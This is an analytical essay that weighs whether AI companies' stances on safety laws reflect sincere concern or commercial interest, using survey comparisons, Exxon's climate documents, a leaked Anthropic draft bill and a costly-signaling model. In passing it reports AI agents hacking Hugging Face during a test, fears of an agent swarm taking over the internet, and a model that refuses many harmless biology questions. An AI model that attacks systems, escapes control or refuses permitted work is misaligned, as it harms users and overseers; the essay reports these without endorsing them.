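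Former employees are a closer comparison, because they have seen much of what their old colleagues saw. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both left OpenAI, publicly criticized its opposition to SB 1047. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies later urged Governor Newsom to sign the bill. OpenAI's opposition therefore can't simply have followed from what people inside the company knew. But former employees who speak out are not typical. Some leave because they are worried, while people who leave for a better salary rarely speak out. Some still own shares in the company, and others go to work for groups that campaign for regulation. These statements show that informed people without the company's interest can support the bill, but without a representative survey of former employees, we can't tell how many do.

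Suppose such a survey found that 90% of Larkfield's researchers favor outside audits, compared with 40% of academics who do the same kind of research. If the two groups differ only in where they work, about 40% of Larkfield's researchers would have favored audits anyway. The other 50 percentage points must come from something about Larkfield, which could be the shares its researchers own, the kind of people its managers hire or what the researchers have learned from unreleased models. If 90% of the academics also favored audits, there would be no difference for the company's interest to explain.

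Even when people with no stake agree with a company, its own reasons might be different. Larkfield's executives could back the audit bill to ruin a rival while their researchers, and every academic in the country, backed it out of fear. Agreement among people with no stake does show that the company could have reached its position without having an interest in it. That makes the belief-based account more probable, because it removes the objection that nobody would believe such a thing unless paid to.

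Optimism about AI can also be compared with the views of people who have less to gain. In Pew's survey, 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Huang and Andreessen share their optimism with many people who don't sell chips or own startups, so we don't need their fortunes to explain it. But this shared optimism doesn't explain their opposition to particular rules, since most of the same experts feared too little regulation. Similarly, concern about AI's dangers doesn't by itself explain support for a particular safety law. A professor who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still think that SB 53 is useless, or that the RAISE Act is worse than nothing. To find out whether Anthropic's position on a bill needs a commercial explanation, researchers would have to ask people with no stake about that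 bill, but surveys of AI experts have mostly asked about the danger.

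## Comparing what a developer says in public, in private and over time

When two companies disagree about a bill, a critic can always attribute the disagreement to some difference that nobody measured. An analyst can avoid much of this problem by comparing one company's statements with each other. If Larkfield tells voters that its models could kill millions and tells its board that they are harmless, the difference probably has to do with the audience, because the models are the same. The analyst can also compare what the founders said about AI before they had a company with what they said later, and check what had changed each time they took a new position.

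### ExxonMobil's documents

In 2015 journalists reported that scientists at the oil company Exxon had been warning its managers about global warming since the late 1970s. The company, by then ExxonMobil, accused the journalists of quoting selectively and told people to read all the documents and make up their own minds. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes of Harvard University did so and published their results in 2017.

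They collected 187 documents from 1977 to 2014: 32 internal ones, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", advertisements in the New York Times that looked like opinion pieces. They read each document and recorded whether its authors accepted or doubted that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. They made allowance for doubt in the earlier years, when it was reasonable. They found that 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers accepted human-caused climate change. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt.

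Writing for newspaper readers can explain why the advertorials left out detail, but not why they expressed doubt where the internal documents expressed acceptance. The difference also suited an oil company's interests. Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in this kind of analysis whom ExxonMobil had hired, objected that the study mixed documents from two companies. Exxon and Mobil merged only in 1999, and most of the internal documents came from Exxon while the earlier advertorials came from Mobil. In 2020 Supran and Oreskes added more documents, analyzed the companies separately and concluded that each had misled the public.

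The study shows that the company paid to spread doubts that its own experts mostly didn't share. It doesn't prove that any one person wrote something they knew to be false, because scientists wrote most of the papers and public relations staff wrote the advertorials.

For AI, the analyst has to say in advance whether an explanation predicts that a company's internal documents will describe more or less danger than its public statements. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's warnings are advertising, their internal documents should describe less danger. If a company that opposes safety rules is hiding a danger it knows about, its internal documents should describe more, as Exxon's did about climate change.

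### People perform in private too

O'Mahoney argues that private settings don't systematically reveal people's real reasons, because a colleague, a spouse or a negotiating partner is an audience too. An official writing an internal memo may hide an idealistic motive and cite the national interest instead, to look hard-headed. Similarly, an Anthropic manager who tells the sales team that a safety law will help them beat OpenAI may be giving the reason she thinks salespeople want to hear.

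O'Mahoney would still use private documents when they give a specific reason to doubt a public statement. The Holy Roman Emperor Charles V said publicly that he was making war on two Protestant states because they had broken the peace, but he wrote to his sister that religion was the real cause and that the pretext served to divide his enemies. The letter is convincing because Charles admits the deception and explains its purpose. By contrast, when Jonathan Renshon compared President Kennedy's public speeches with secret recordings of his 1962 talks with advisers, he found that Kennedy expressed strikingly similar beliefs in both.

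Short quotations from private papers are also easy to misread. In 1931 Stanley Hornbeck of the US State Department wrote that refusing to recognize Japan's conquest of Manchuria would show that the powers "mean business". Several historians took this to mean he expected the policy to work. But Hornbeck had put the phrase in quotation marks himself, and he wrote elsewhere that the policy would be nearly useless. He was apparently answering critics in the press.

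Another problem is that private documents from AI companies often come out because someone in a dispute selected them. In March 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI, the company published an email that Sutskever had sent him in January 2016, shortly after OpenAI launched with a promise to share its research. Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, and that until then sharing everything was good for recruiting. In private, then, he favored openness partly for commercial reasons and later secrecy for safety. But in 2023, as we have seen, he told a reporter that competition mattered more than safety in OpenAI's decision to stop publishing its models. The email and the interview each give a different picture of his motives. Sutskever was also writing to Musk, who was known to fear AI.

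### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

In June 2023 TIME published European Commission documents about OpenAI's lobbying the year before. EU lawmakers were considering whether to treat general-purpose AI systems as "high-risk", a category with strict duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. OpenAI argued in a paper it sent to officials in September 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The European Parliament's version of the act later left such models out of the category and gave them separate, lighter duties. When TIME's story appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just toured world capitals calling for regulation. OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked for its comments.

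This looks like Exxon's pattern, but it is much weaker evidence. Altman's speeches came months after the paper, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between. He was also talking about different models. On May 16, 2023, he asked the US Senate for an agency to license models above a certain level of capability, which GPT-3 would surely not have reached. Someone could consistently think that GPT-3 is fairly harmless and that its successors will need a license.

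Altman's statements that May were closer together. Eight days after the Senate hearing, he said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, and two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The American license would have applied mostly to future models, and the European rules to products OpenAI was already selling. A company that wants to look responsible while giving up little would welcome the license and resist the European rules, but so would a company that honestly thinks only future models are dangerous.

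It would help to know what OpenAI told American officials in private about the license. If it asked for a threshold just above its own next model, the distant licensing rule was never meant to burden it. A request for a threshold that its next model would cross would be hard to explain as a wish to look responsible with little burden to itself.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Readers could compare the draft with two public documents, the June policy framework *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) and Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

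In the essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

| Topic | June framework | The essay's three steps | October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model | An agency could forbid release if evaluations are missing or find a significant risk, perhaps only by going to court | Companies and democratic governments agree on limits to the rate of progress | A federal court could block a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
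| State laws | Congress shouldn't override them unless it passes a law at least as strong as the framework | Not covered | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Evaluators | Government standards and possibly licenses | They work inside the company, with access like an employee's | They register with the Commerce Department, without standards or licenses |

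This account of the draft's terms follows Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so fraud and smaller accidents would not count, as Mother Jones pointed out in *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

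The threshold may not cover the risk described in the essay. Amodei expected a swarm that could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but only in six to twelve months. A court might well decide that a risk so far off is not imminent, and the Commerce Department could not then block the models he was most worried about.

Critics concluded that Anthropic was protecting itself. Hashim wrote that its business interests seemed to be winning out over its safety concerns. Under the draft, the court would decide without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of not issuing an order. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, wrote that Anthropic feared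 enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone.

In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the June framework into legislative language and left out things the company would ultimately like. He said the ideas about pacing were too new to include and the thresholds came from California law. He also said that some members of Congress won't support a bill unless it limits state regulation, so a workable bill has to deal with that. He promised to revise the wording on state law.

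The reply is a fair answer on the role of the courts. The June framework had listed court enforcement as one way to guard against an overbearing agency, so Anthropic was asking for much the same thing in private as in public. The reply is weaker on state law, because Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had repeated in June that Congress shouldn't override the states without a law as strong as the framework. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, argued that the draft was weaker than the framework and so didn't meet Anthropic's own condition.

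A compromise should also be no weaker than what the other side has already accepted. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July, would override many of the same state laws. But according to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The need for Republican votes explains overriding those state laws better than it explains blocking suspensions.

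Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI offered a less commercial explanation. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He wrote that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency powers for fear that a president would abuse them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to fear this, since the government had forced it to disable two models in June. But distrust of the president doesn't explain why California's courts should lose the power to stop a model, while a wish to avoid being shut down by anyone explains both limits. However, the draft would also have let a court halt a laboratory's *internal* use of a dangerous model, which Mowshowitz counted as a big improvement. A company that cared only about its freedom to operate would be unlikely to propose that.

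On balance, the draft supports self-protection as an explanation of the clause on states, but offers little evidence about the rest. Anthropic wrote it to persuade legislators, so it is hardly private in the way Exxon's internal memos were. We still don't know what Anthropic's executives said to one another about the clause.

In November, after the criticism, Amodei set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), they would let the government block both the release and the internal training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Amodei may have thought harder about the danger, or the leak may have embarrassed Anthropic into asking for more. The next text Anthropic shows to legislators in confidence would be better evidence for deciding between these explanations than another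 essay.

### Audits without liability

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) sees evidence of self-interest in the fact that Amodei asks for audits in his September essay but doesn't mention product liability, which would let people sue a developer for the harm its models do. The columnist makes the familiar point that large companies can bear fixed costs such as audits more easily, and adds that liability grows with what a product does, so it would cost Anthropic more.

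The point about fixed costs is right. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The same contract would take 40% of the revenue of a developer that earns $500 million a year. But no law requires a contract of that size, and the June framework covers only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. Audits could therefore financially strain only the developers just above those thresholds.

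The two main charges against Anthropic, that it wants expensive audits to ruin its rivals and that it wants lax ones to spare itself, also conflict here, because the same clause can't do both. Bullock complained that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". If so, the audits in the draft bill would be too cheap to keep anyone out of the market.

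A developer that sincerely fears catastrophe has good reason to prefer audits to liability. A company can't pay more in damages than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over, and no one could collect damages after human extinction. A developer is therefore likely to leave out liability whether its motive is sincere concern or self-interest.

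Anthropic has also taken positions on liability elsewhere. The June framework says that complying with federal rules shouldn't give a developer immunity from lawsuits under state law. In 2024, Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 that would reduce enforcement before any harm occurred and rely more on holding developers responsible afterward. That is close to the opposite of the preference the columnist attributes to the company. His case would be much stronger if Anthropic lobbied against a bill on liability.

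### Scoring documents with language models

Supran and Oreskes read their documents themselves. Researchers who compare what developers tell different audiences may want to use a language model instead, because it can score thousands of documents in an afternoon. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, found a serious problem with this approach.

They used the European Commission's 2020 consultation, in which businesses reported less concern about AI than others did. They had both survey answers and a written submission from 348 respondents. They asked a language model to rate each submission from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and the weight given to explainability (being able to explain an AI system's decisions). They ran the model five times, and the ratings agreed almost perfectly (above 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement).

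But the ratings correlated very weakly with the respondents' own answers (0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability). One reason is that the researchers asked the model whether the text talks about safety risks, whereas the survey asked people how concerned they were. Nearly everyone who mentions safety to a regulator sounds concerned about it, so the ratings could be repeatable without showing who was more concerned.

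The researchers then put both scores on a common scale and subtracted each respondent's survey score from the text score. Business associations had the largest positive gap, at 1.0, while public authorities had a gap of −0.7. These gaps don't prove that lobbyists exaggerate the dangers of AI in public. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina warn against reading them as a measure of strategic intent, since writing conventions and differences in expertise could produce the same gaps.

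Because the text scores barely correlate with the survey scores, much of the pattern could appear even if the text scores were random. Suppose a group's survey answers are 1 point below average and the model's ratings are random. The group's average text score will be about 0, so its gap will be about +1, and the group will seem to exaggerate. The survey answers weren't private either, since respondents gave them to the same Commission.

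Before using a model to rate Anthropic's or OpenAI's documents, a researcher should have people rate a sample by hand and check that the model's ratings match theirs. She should ask the same question about every document, whatever its audience. She should also remove the companies' names, because the model's training data may include many accusations against both.

### What founders said before they had companies

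The timing test is whether a belief came before the interest that supposedly explains it, and for several AI founders it did. Shane Legg discussed how dangerous a superintelligent machine could be in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon in October 2014. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in a second part he called on governments to regulate it. Amodei helped write a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

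The same goes for some people on the other side. Mark Zuckerberg called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible" in 2017, long before Meta published the weights of its large language models or faced SB 1047. The test doesn't work for Huang, because Nvidia has been selling chips since the 1990s and there is no earlier record of his views to check.

Like Amodei's worries in 2013, the early warnings are evidence against the idea that the companies' leaders invented the danger, but they don't establish what motivates Altman or Amodei now. O'Mahoney describes a study by Elizabeth Saunders, who measured American presidents' beliefs before they took office because leaders in a crisis may say things just to justify what they are doing. Her method assumes that people's beliefs carry over into their later decisions. O'Mahoney thinks it's reasonable to expect some consistency, but gives the example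 of someone who eats spaghetti because he likes the taste and later avoids it in company for fear of embarrassment, even though his tastes haven't changed.

Similarly, Altman may fear superintelligence as much as he did in 2015 and still choose between two bills by what they would cost OpenAI. An early fear can also create a commercial interest. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This private message is consistent with what he wrote on his blog about the danger, but it also contains the argument for starting a company, and a company needs investors, customers and permission to operate.

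### OpenAI on licensing

A change of position can be more informative than a long-held belief, provided the analyst finds out what changed before it.

| Date | OpenAI's position | Change in its interests | Change in the evidence on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman asks the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models | ChatGPT and GPT-4 have given it a clear lead | GPT-4 is much more capable than earlier models |
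| March to May 2025 | It asks for voluntary federal testing and no separate state rules, and Altman calls mandatory approval before release "disastrous" | A cheap Chinese rival, DeepSeek, has appeared, and the new administration dislikes regulation | In February OpenAI reports that its models may soon help novices make known biological weapons |
| June 2026 | It proposes mandatory government evaluation before release, without a power to block | Rivals are catching up or ahead, and a share offering is in prospect | Mythos has shown how well a model can find security flaws |
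| September 2026 | It calls for mandatory national safety rules | The midterm elections are near | In July its own agents hack Hugging Face |

Under the June proposal, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it, a developer could release its model if the government evaluators missed their deadline. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* summarizes the essay in which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the September call. Lehane also endorsed four California bills.

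Between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI turned against licensing, although its own evidence of danger had grown. Fear of AI can't explain that reversal. An explanation by interest fits better, because the competition and the government had changed. Altman said that requiring approvals would make America lose its lead, and he may have believed this. DeepSeek had made Chinese competition look closer, which was new evidence for that belief. But a license would also have delayed OpenAI's products, so the argument about China favored the company's sales.

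OpenAI's return to supporting mandatory rules in 2026 is harder to explain. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April could have prompted it, since OpenAI proposed mandatory evaluations in June. The Hugging Face attack came in July, so it can't have prompted that proposal. It may explain why OpenAI asked for more in September, but so may the approaching elections. OpenAI is also still asking for less than it did in 2023, even though the models are far more dangerous now. An evaluation that can't stop a release is much less of a burden than the license Altman asked for then.

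### Anthropic on testing and pausing

Amodei's requests to government similarly weakened for a time, then grew stronger again. In 2023 he recommended a "testing and auditing regime" to the Senate, according to The American Conservative. In 2024 and 2025 Anthropic mostly asked for transparency, and in June 2026 it asked for mandatory testing again. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in the middle period the form the risks would take was unclear, so detailed rules might have missed them, and transparency "felt like all that was possible". He says Mythos then removed any doubt.

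That explains the change in 2026 well, since the new evidence came about two months before the new request, but it doesn't explain as well why he asked for testing in 2023, when the risks were even less clear. Political convenience probably accounts for part of the dip, and Amodei more or less concedes this in his remark about what was possible.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, is a harder case. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were moving ahead rapidly.

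Both Anthropic's financial interest and the evidence of danger had changed by then. The company raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion, so a pause would have cost its investors far more than in 2023. Its models had also become more dangerous. In May 2025 it had put stricter safeguards on one because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The added danger should have made the promise to pause more valuable, but Anthropic dropped the promise as it became more likely to require a pause, as an interest-based account predicts.

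Kaplan's reason is coherent, but it wasn't new. A footnote in the October 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a less careful competitor was about to overtake it. Since then, Washington had become more hostile to regulation, so an agreement binding everyone looked further away. A sincere company might give up a unilateral promise for that reason. It is difficult to say how much weight this reason deserves compared with the $30 billion.

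Seven months later Amodei was asking everyone to slow down. The reversal is smaller than it seems, because he was asking for a coordinated slowdown, and his September essay committed Anthropic unconditionally only to letting outside evaluators in. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead has more to gain than one that is behind from an agreement that holds everyone to the same pace. But the Hugging Face attack, only two months before the essay, was new evidence of danger. In November Amodei added that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for others to agree.

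## Judging whether a costly act shows sincere concern

Essays about the dangers of AI and calls for regulation cost a developer very little. A company that feared its own models would publish them, and so would a company that only wanted to seem afraid. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and we learn almost nothing from them. So people who want to know whether a developer is sincere look for acts that cost it money, such as the delay in training that Amodei announced in November 2026. But even a very expensive act can show nothing about the motives behind it.

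### How a cost can be informative

The economist Michael Spence worked out the basic idea for job seekers in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). He imagined an employer who can't tell more productive applicants from less productive ones before hiring them. The less productive applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the more productive ones are worth 2. An amount y of education costs the less productive applicants y, in money and effort, and the more productive ones only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everybody else.

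A less productive applicant ends up with 2 − y* if she gets the education and 1 if she skips it, so she skips it when y* is more than 1. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − y*/2 if she gets it, which is better than 1 when y* is less than 2. If the employer sets y* at 1.5, only the more productive applicants get the education, and he is right to pay them more, even if they learned nothing useful. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice, and he couldn't use it to tell them apart.

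In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) applied similar reasoning to governments and distinguished two ways to make a threat or promise costly. A government can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as mobilizing troops, or tie its hands by making a commitment that its leaders will suffer for breaking. Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind, although he noted that the logic doesn't seem to hold in every real case. Anthropic tied its hands with its 2023 promise to pause training, but dropping the promise doesn't seem to have hurt the company much.

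In October 2023 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published a report on costly signals in AI. One of its case studies was about companies that release large language models. It contrasted OpenAI, which had published a long document on GPT-4's risks when it released the model, with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot, Claude. (One of the report's authors, Helen Toner, was on OpenAI's board at the time.)

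According to *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), Amodei has compared the decision to hold Claude back in 2022 to a prisoner's dilemma, in which the market rewards companies for taking risks and punishes them for being careful. We should judge Anthropic's motives by how much it thought it was giving up, which may not have been very much. The sacrifice looks enormous in hindsight because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022 and took the market, but nobody knew beforehand how many people would want a chatbot.

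In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) ran experiments on how credible people find different signals. For three of the four kinds, a signal with a small cost was no more credible than one with no cost, while a signal with a large cost was much more credible. The exception was a cost that the sender pays up front and can recover by keeping its word.

### When a cost separates sincere from opportunistic developers

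Suppose a developer is considering a costly act that would make AI safer. Let c be the act's cost, b the developer's gain from being believed, and s the value that a sincere developer places on safety itself, meaning what it would pay for the added safety if nobody ever found out. An opportunistic developer gains only b, so it acts only if b is at least c. A sincere developer gains b and s, so it acts if b + s is at least c. The act tells them apart only if the sincere developer would do it and the opportunistic one wouldn't:

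b < c ≤ b + s

Let b be 300 and s be 200, in millions of dollars. A cost of 400 separates the sincere developer from the opportunist, because the sincere developer would gain 100 and the opportunist would lose 100. A cost of 250 doesn't, because even the opportunist would gain 50. Spence's applicants differed in what education cost them. Here both developers spend the same amount, but the sincere one also values the safety it gets, which has the same effect as a lower cost.

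In the formula, c is the cost of the act minus any return that doesn't depend on what people think of the developer's motives. If a safeguard costs $400 million but prevents $200 million in lawsuits, c is only $200 million, and an opportunist would pay it.

An outsider rarely knows b. Suppose an analyst thinks b is equally likely to be any value from 100 to 500, and s is still 200. The last three columns of the table show what she can conclude from seeing the act.

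| Cost | Who acts if b is exactly 300 | Chance that an opportunist acts | Chance that a sincere developer acts | Likelihood ratio in favor of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Both | 62.5% | 100% | 1.6 |
| 400 | Only the sincere developer | 25% | 75% | 3 |
| 550 | Neither | 0% | 37.5% | No limit |

When she knew b, the cost of 400 perfectly separated sincere developers from insincere ones, but now it favors sincerity by only 3 to 1. On these assumptions, a developer that pays 550 must be sincere, but most sincere developers wouldn't pay that much.

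The formula also assumes that both developers gain equally from being believed, which may be wrong. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States could reassure other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to destroy them. They argue that sinking costs would do little good, because an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a peaceful one does. The same could be true of a developer that wants a reputation for safety so that regulators will leave it alone while it cuts corners. If this reputation is worth 550 to the opportunist and 300 to the sincere developer, the opportunist will accept any cost the sincere developer will accept, so no cost would deter only the opportunist.

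Patell and Guest also point out that the people in charge and their aims change. Even a convincing sacrifice by Anthropic in 2022 is weaker evidence about the company in 2026, which has new investors and thousands of new employees.

### The argument is usually about b

Most people who argue about Anthropic's sacrifices agree that they cost something but disagree about what Anthropic got in return. In Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, says that the market will reward safe AI and that no one asks for a less safe product. The investor Gavin Baker thinks Dario Amodei's warnings have fueled a backlash against the industry, particularly against data centers, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). If Baker is right, b could be negative for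 some of what Anthropic does. In the same dispute, Sacks replied to Dario Amodei that rich industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules they want. If Anthropic is doing this, b would be large.

There is some tension between what Dario and Daniela Amodei say. The stronger Daniela Amodei's case that safety is good business, the less we can infer about Anthropic's motives from its spending on safety.

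The gain also varies from one act to another. A bank might pay extra for a careful supplier, but it has little reason to care whether that supplier also sells to Chinese companies. So it doesn't make sense to apply one value of b to everything Anthropic has done.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

After Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that the company's response to its critics still avoided the main issue. He listed nine things Anthropic had done that fit poorly with its warnings. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei replied on X on October 21 with a list of nine decisions from the past year that he said were good for safety and very costly for the business. Amodei also conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the things Calvin listed better.

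Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the reply, agrees that the decisions were expensive. But he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public can't see. An act a company was forced into isn't evidence of what it values, however much it cost. So for each decision we need to know the cost, the commercial return the company could expect, and whether it could have done otherwise.

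The length of the lists doesn't matter much, because each man chose which decisions to count.

### Biology filters

Anthropic's models refuse so many harmless questions about biology that biologists joke about it, and Amodei says competitors advertise their models as more permissive. He doesn't say how much business Anthropic has lost as a result. If biomedical customers would otherwise have brought in 3% of Anthropic's revenue and the refusals drove away a fifth of them, the loss would be about $200 million in the first nine months of 2026.

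A developer whose model helped someone make a biological weapon could face ruinous lawsuits and might have to shut down, so even a developer that cared only about its own interests would want filters. The evidence of sincere concern is how much stricter Anthropic's filters are than that developer's would be. The extra strictness probably does little for Anthropic's reputation, because the customers most likely to notice it are the scientists whose questions it blocks.

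Anthropic also seems to have had a choice. Competitors sell more permissive models in the same market, so the law evidently doesn't require filters as strict as Anthropic's. A company that cared only about sales would loosen the filters even if, as a skeptic could say, they are strict because Anthropic is bad at building them. Amodei does admit that months of work on them haven't solved the problem. Anthropic could loosen them any day, so the sacrifice is current, unlike the delay of Claude in 2022. The filters are good evidence of concern about biological weapons, although we would need to know how many customers Anthropic has lost to say how good.

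### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, once it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, it let a small group of partners use them for defense. Amodei says the company probably gave up a good part of a several-month lead. In October, by Anthropic's own assessment, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. By that measure, the lead lasted about eight months, and for half of that time Anthropic did not sell the models to the general public.

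The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was roughly $15 billion, or about $10 billion every four months. If an immediate release would have raised sales by 10%, the delay cost about $1 billion; if it would have raised them by half, about $5 billion. These figures are a little too high, because any developer tests a new model for some weeks before selling it, and only the delay beyond that is a sacrifice.

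The return on delaying Mythos is much harder to estimate than the cost. *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem*, a column in Mint, suggested that the power of Mythos would help Amodei repair relations with the Trump administration while the company presented itself as responsible. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. Investors had valued it at $380 billion in February, so if its restraint raised that valuation by 1%, its owners would gain $3.8 billion. But losing several months of a lead might have lowered the valuation by more than that. Nobody outside the company can confidently say which effect Anthropic expected to be larger, so the delay is weaker evidence of sincere concern than its cost suggests.

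No law kept Anthropic from releasing the models earlier, but it may not have had enough computing power to serve a big new model to everyone. If so, the release date should match the arrival of new chips rather than the completion of the safeguards. *Kayfable* (Alberto, 2026) reports that in June, Fable 5, the first model of its class that Anthropic released to the public, passed questions about cybersecurity, biology and AI research to a weaker model. This counts somewhat against the chip explanation, because a company that was only short of chips would have had no reason to ration by subject.

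### The clash with the Defense Department

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, according to the introduction to an interview with Amodei in The Singju Post (2026). But a week later, *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) still described the designation as a threat officials might carry out.

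The contract itself was small. Patell and Guest put the ceiling on the Pentagon's AI awards to Anthropic and three other developers at $200 million, which is about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The designation was a much greater danger because it could stop defense contractors from using Claude in their military work. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, said Boeing could use Claude to build commercial jets but not fighter jets. If Anthropic's leaders saw a one in ten chance of losing $10 billion in sales, the expected loss was $1 billion, or five times the contract.

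Anthropic gained something from refusing. People chalked messages of support outside its headquarters, and Albergotti thought the company briefly had the upper hand. But its leaders may not have expected this when they refused.

Anthropic could have accepted the department's terms, at least at first. Once it had publicly stated its two limits, giving in would have embarrassed it in front of its employees and supporters, so an opportunist that had entered the dispute by mistake might also have held firm. Whatever Anthropic refused in private before then is therefore the most informative evidence of its motives.

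Some of the damage was accidental. While the White House was looking for a way to calm things down, The Information obtained a memo in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and called Trump a petty dictator. The administration was furious and Amodei apologized. This may have been the most damaging part of the affair, but it shouldn't count as a costly signal, because that requires a loss the company was willing to accept, and Anthropic didn't choose this one.

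### Refusing Chinese-controlled customers

Amodei says Anthropic was the first frontier company to stop selling to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through other countries, and as far as he knows it is still the only one. His reason is that such sales would help China's military and intelligence services. He calls the lost business significant but gives no figure. Since other developers hadn't done the same, Anthropic probably wasn't legally required to stop these sales.

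It did have a possible commercial motive, to prevent copying. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and Anthropic told the US Senate that the Chinese company Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack against it (Quartz, 2026). Amodei says distillation generally isn't a major commercial threat, but that is a little hard to believe, because Anthropic has written that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, and it earns most of its revenue from its newest models.

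We can test the commercial motive by looking at which companies the ban covers. A company worried only about copying would turn away AI developers of any nationality but still sell to a Chinese-owned retailer that wanted help with customer complaints. Anthropic turns away all companies under Chinese control, which is more than it would need to do to prevent copying. The policy fits Amodei's stated reason better, although it might also please the US government.

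### Computing power and automated research

Calvin's strongest complaints are that Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion of computing power and that it spends heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. A company does these things to make money, so it is useful to ask whether a sincere developer would have refrained.

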